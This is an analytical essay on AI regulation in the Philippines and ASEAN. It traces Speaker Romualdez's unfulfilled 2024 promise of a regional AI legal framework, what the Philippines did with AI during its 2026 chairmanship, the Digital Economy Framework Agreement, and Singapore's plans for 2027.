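At a symposium in June 2025, Erika Fille Legara, who heads the Philippines' Center for AI Research, argued that adopting ethical principles was not enough and that ungoverned AI exposed people to discrimination, misinformation and exclusion. The organisers called for enforceable rules, according to *AI without rules can harm the public, experts warn*, published by PIDS, a government think tank. Benitez adds that a credible law would give businesses more confidence, which challenges Uy's assumption that regulation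 limits opportunity. Some of Uy's own remarks also support enforceable rules. He said that many platforms had few or no staff in the Philippines and that governments had no control over them, which is a good reason not to rely on their goodwill.

Uy could reply that AI changes too quickly for broad, fixed rules. Dominic Ligot, the expert Uy's department nominated to the safety report's advisory panel, favoured a "soft and domain-specific approach" for this reason, according to Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's website (2025). Ferrer goes further, arguing that Congress is trying to regulate an AI economy that the Philippines does not have. This is a fair objection to heavy obligations on developers, of whom the country may have few, but it is less convincing as an objection to rules for the banks, employers and agencies that use AI built elsewhere.

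A stronger reply would be about enforcement. In the August interview, Uy said that his cybersecurity group had lost about seven people to private companies that paid two or three times as much. A department in that position would struggle to audit algorithms across the whole economy, and a law doesn't protect people if it isn't enforced. But some duties need far less expertise to enforce. An inspector can check whether a bank tells customers that it uses AI, or whether an employer lets rejected applicants ask for a human review, without understanding how the model works. The ASEAN Guide already recommends both, and Uy's warning about over-legislation gives little reason to keep them voluntary.

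## What became of the Philippine plan for an ASEAN AI framework?

On 17 January 2024, House Speaker Martin Romualdez told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the Philippines would present a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. According to Reuters, the framework would set rules for the region and draw on the country's draft legislation. The Philippines has since completed its year as chair, and there is no public sign that it presented such a framework. ASEAN did sign a binding agreement on digital trade that touches on AI, but talks on it began before Romualdez spoke.

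### The offer in Davos

Sixteen days after the speech, the digital ministers endorsed the voluntary ASEAN Guide. A bank can ignore the Guide's advice on biased lending software, but under a legal framework like the one Romualdez promised, doing so might have been illegal.

Reuters did not identify the draft legislation he meant, so it is impossible to tell how strict his framework would have been. Several AI bills were pending in the House at the time. One of them, House Bill 7396, filed by Representative Robert Ace Barbers in 2023, would have created a national AI development authority. No evidence shows whether the Davos offer was based on that bill, another one, or a text that legislators were still preparing.

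Romualdez also could not make the offer on his own, because he needed the president and his ministers to put a legal text before ASEAN. Under the Philippine constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, while the House has no vote. ASEAN's legislators have their own forum, the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly, but governments can ignore its resolutions. As President Marcos's cousin, Romualdez was well placed to ask for support, but Uy is not known to have commented on the idea, and his later warning against over-legislation does not suggest enthusiasm.

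### What the plan depended on

To offer its neighbours a model law, the Philippines needed a law of its own, or at least a bill close to passing. Philippine bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of its three-year term. The Congress sitting when Romualdez spoke in Davos ended in June 2025 without passing a general AI law, so legislators had to start again. In the new Congress, Representative Benitez introduced his broad AI bill in the House, and Senator Pia Cayetano proposed a national AI commission in Senate Bill 25. In mid-2026, halfway through the Philippine chairmanship, commentators were still arguing over whether the country should have a general AI law.

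The government's own work on AI rules was a poor substitute for what Romualdez had promised. Uy's department was leading that work in early 2025, when Batapa-Sigue called for a single national framework. Departments can instruct public agencies and advise companies, but they generally need a statute to impose new penalties. Without a statute, a national framework would have been closer to the existing ASEAN Guide than to Romualdez's promise.

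Uy left office in March 2025, and Romualdez resigned as speaker that September, less than four months before the Philippines took over as chair of ASEAN. Romualdez's successor, Faustino Dy III, called in February 2026 for AI laws across the region. But national parliaments could pass such laws without any ASEAN text, so Dy's call is weak evidence that the plan for a common framework had survived.

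Even a finished Philippine law might have come too late. ASEAN's digital trade agreement took two years and eight months to negotiate and was signed almost six months later. At that pace, talks on an AI treaty would have had to begin in late 2023, before the Davos speech, for leaders to adopt it in November 2026. A proposal first presented in January 2026 could at best have produced a decision to start negotiating.

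### What the Philippines did with AI as chair

The Philippines put most of its effort into getting small firms to use AI. At their meeting in Cebu on 8 May 2026, ASEAN's leaders welcomed 19 "priority economic deliverables" that the Philippines had chosen for its year as chair (chair's statement, ASEAN 2026). One was AI-powered growth for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up about 95 percent of businesses in the region. The leaders said they looked forward to adopting a declaration on this.

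They also welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub", which would offer these businesses tools, training and advice. It would also give ASEAN members shared computing power on an industrial scale. A company or university training a model in a local language might need that much computing power, though a bakery forecasting its sales would not. The statement contains no budget or opening date for the hub.

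A smaller shared facility already exists. The leaders welcomed ASEAN's first common high-performance computing centre, which is open to all members and provides 4.2 petaflops (4.2 quadrillion calculations per second) from graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. That is useful for academic research but very little compared with the data centres of the leading AI companies.

Other passages deal with AI in hospitals, schools and the media. The leaders also looked forward to an ASEAN AI Summit in the Philippines that September, which was to collect ideas from business and build partnerships for adopting AI. They called repeatedly for responsible use, but they neither proposed a regional AI law nor mentioned the Guide in the parts on the chair's priorities, security and the economy, where such a law would most naturally belong.

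The choice made diplomatic sense because a hub for small businesses doesn't require any government to change its laws, so none has much reason to block it. It also suited a country that, as Uy often said, was anxious not to miss the economic benefits of AI. But it addresses a different problem from the one Romualdez had raised, since training a shopkeeper to use a chatbot doesn't help someone denied a loan because of a faulty credit model.

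### The digital economy agreement

The binding 2026 text that covers AI is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), an agreement on digital trade. Negotiations began in September 2023, four months before the Davos speech, and ended in Manila in late May 2026. Economic ministers from all 11 members signed it there on 14 November, as Silvestre reported in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (2026). DEFA is not the framework Romualdez offered, though the Philippines can take some credit for its completion because it made the signing one of its priorities as chair.

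DEFA may not oblige anyone to do much about AI. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) lists AI among the subjects on which the agreement establishes common rules. ASEAN itself describes the agreement more cautiously. The leaders in Cebu wrote of "cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI". When the talks ended, the chair of the senior economic officials only listed AI among the areas the agreement covers, in a statement released by ASEAN (2026). ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told a meeting in Shanghai in July that cooperation on AI under DEFA was "setting the stage for regulatory frameworks" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*), which implies that any such frameworks would come later.

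A binding agreement can contain promises too loose to enforce. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, for example, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promised only to "endeavour to promote" the adoption of AI governance frameworks. If the AI provisions in DEFA are similar, a government could probably satisfy them by publishing guidance and taking part in joint projects.

Other parts of DEFA may matter more to companies that use AI. For instance, clearer rules on data transfers would help the hypothetical employer that sends applicants' files between Manila and Singapore. Nothing in the officials' accounts suggests that DEFA would give a rejected applicant the right to have a person review the decision.

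According to Singapore's trade ministry, the agreement takes effect 180 days after the signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. Members also have their own approval procedures. Before the talks ended, Philippine trade official Marie Sherylyn Aquia told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement.

### The Manila summit and the AI Safety Network

The leaders held their second summit of the year in Manila from 15 to 17 November. In his opening speech, Marcos said that members had negotiated more than 100 documents during the year, and he pledged to complete all 19 economic priorities before it ended (Millenas, 2026, *Priority economic deliverables to be completed before PH ends ASEAN chairship*). He cited DEFA as one of the achievements. With so many documents negotiated in private, Philippine officials may have proposed a legal framework for AI that was not adopted.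 But a regional AI law would have been a first for ASEAN, so the Philippines would have had strong reason to announce one.

Much of the AI news from Manila was about partners outside the region:

- India and ASEAN committed themselves to the responsible use of AI in disaster management, including early warning, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).
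- Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security. The report comes from the Vietnamese service of a Russian state outlet, Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026).
- Malaysia wanted ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).
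- The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said developing countries needed a stronger voice in setting the rules for new technologies, as Silvestre reported in *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits* (2026).

These are commitments to cooperate and calls for others to do so, and none of them binds companies. The leaders also adopted a Philippine-led declaration against fraudulent recruitment, including online job offers that lure workers into trafficking and scam operations. This is close to Uy's concern about cross-border online abuse, though the declaration is about recruitment rather than AI.

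ASEAN's main project on AI risks is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE, which the digital ministers backed in Bangkok in January 2025. That October, under Malaysia's chairmanship, the leaders adopted a declaration on setting it up. In his Shanghai speech, Kao described it as a way for governments, universities and industry to work together on safety risks, and said ASEAN would formally establish it in 2026. It is unclear whether that had happened by the end of the Manila summit, or whether the leaders adopted the declaration on AI for small businesses they had planned for it.

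The network could be valuable even without legal powers. Most ASEAN members would struggle to test advanced models alone, and a warning from one government about a dangerous system could help the other ten. But ASEAN would still depend on national regulators, where they exist, to order a company to withdraw a product.

### Should ASEAN have binding AI rules?

Uy argued that no country can police deepfakes alone, which is one reason to want common rules. Kao made a broader argument in Shanghai, warning that AI would become harder to steer the longer it developed "without universal rules". But the ASEAN measures he then described were the voluntary Guide, its companion texts and the safety network.

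Bargaining power may be an even better reason for a country like the Philippines to want regional rules, given Uy's complaint that governments had no control over the platforms. A large AI company might ignore a Philippine demand to appoint a local representative, or withdraw a product from the country rather than adapt it. Either would be harder if 11 governments, with about 700 million people in total, made the same demand. Common rules could also save smaller firms the cost of complying with a different law in each country, if those rules replaced national ones instead of adding to them.

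ASEAN can also make binding agreements. Its law ministers signed an extradition treaty in November 2025, a year before DEFA. But under both agreements, each government gets something from the others, such as a fugitive or easier access to a market. Much of AI regulation covers activity within a country, such as a bank scoring a borrower or an employer screening applicants. Vietnam gains little if the Philippines promises to regulate its own recruiters. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest for harms that cross borders, and much weaker for the everyday uses that most of the Guide covers.

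A treaty may achieve little even against harms that do cross borders. Smoke from land and forest fires has drifted between Southeast Asian countries for decades, and ASEAN members signed an agreement on it in 2002. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014. In Cebu, ASEAN's leaders acknowledged that haze still did major damage to health and the economy, and the centre meant to coordinate the response was not yet fully operational. An AI treaty could also achieve little if the countries that needed to change the most were the slowest to join.

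A treaty would be difficult to agree because any member could block it. Singapore prefers voluntary frameworks, some poorer members would struggle to enforce anything stricter, and Vietnam would be unlikely to want to rewrite its new AI law so soon to comply with a regional text. Each new national law adds to the difficulty, because a common framework must then accommodate or replace it.

Vietnam's law also weakened the Philippine case for using its legislation as the regional model. Romualdez had wanted to base ASEAN's rules on Philippine legislation, but the Philippines took over as chair without an AI law, when Vietnam already had one.

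DEFA could be a model for getting around some of these obstacles. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters after the signing that countries that are ready can go ahead with a project and let others join later, so that ASEAN does not have to move at the pace of "the slowest member", as Cepeda reported. A few governments could do the same for AI, starting with a narrow duty such as preserving evidence when a deepfake crosses a border. But the countries where people have the least protection would probably join last. Still, this looks more achievable than a general AI law for all 11 members, and it is closer to the limited treaty Uy had in mind for online abuse.

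### Singapore's plans for 2027

Marcos handed the chairmanship to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on 17 November. Wong's theme is "deeper integration, wider partnerships", and he wants further steps towards a single market where businesses can operate more easily across borders, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, had set out the plans for AI at a conference in Jakarta in June. She intends to build on the Philippine work with small businesses, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). Singapore will invest more in shared resources for the region, including language models, training programmes and toolkits for AI governance. Her example was SEA-LION, an open-source model trained on Southeast Asian languages and downloaded more than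 200,000 times.

Teo also promised to "align" AI governance across the region. This is the closest Singapore has come to taking up Romualdez's idea, though she does not seem to mean a common law. She said that ASEAN's strength "has never been about being the same", and warned that overly burdensome restrictions on data could hold back innovation and make it harder for small firms to expand. Toolkits and compatible guidance would fit those remarks much better than a treaty.

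Singapore is in a stronger position to deliver its plans than the Philippines was. Through IMDA it already chairs ASEAN's working group on AI, so in 2027 it will chair both the group and ASEAN itself. It will also oversee the start of DEFA. The early projects Gan mentioned are digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, and none is about AI.
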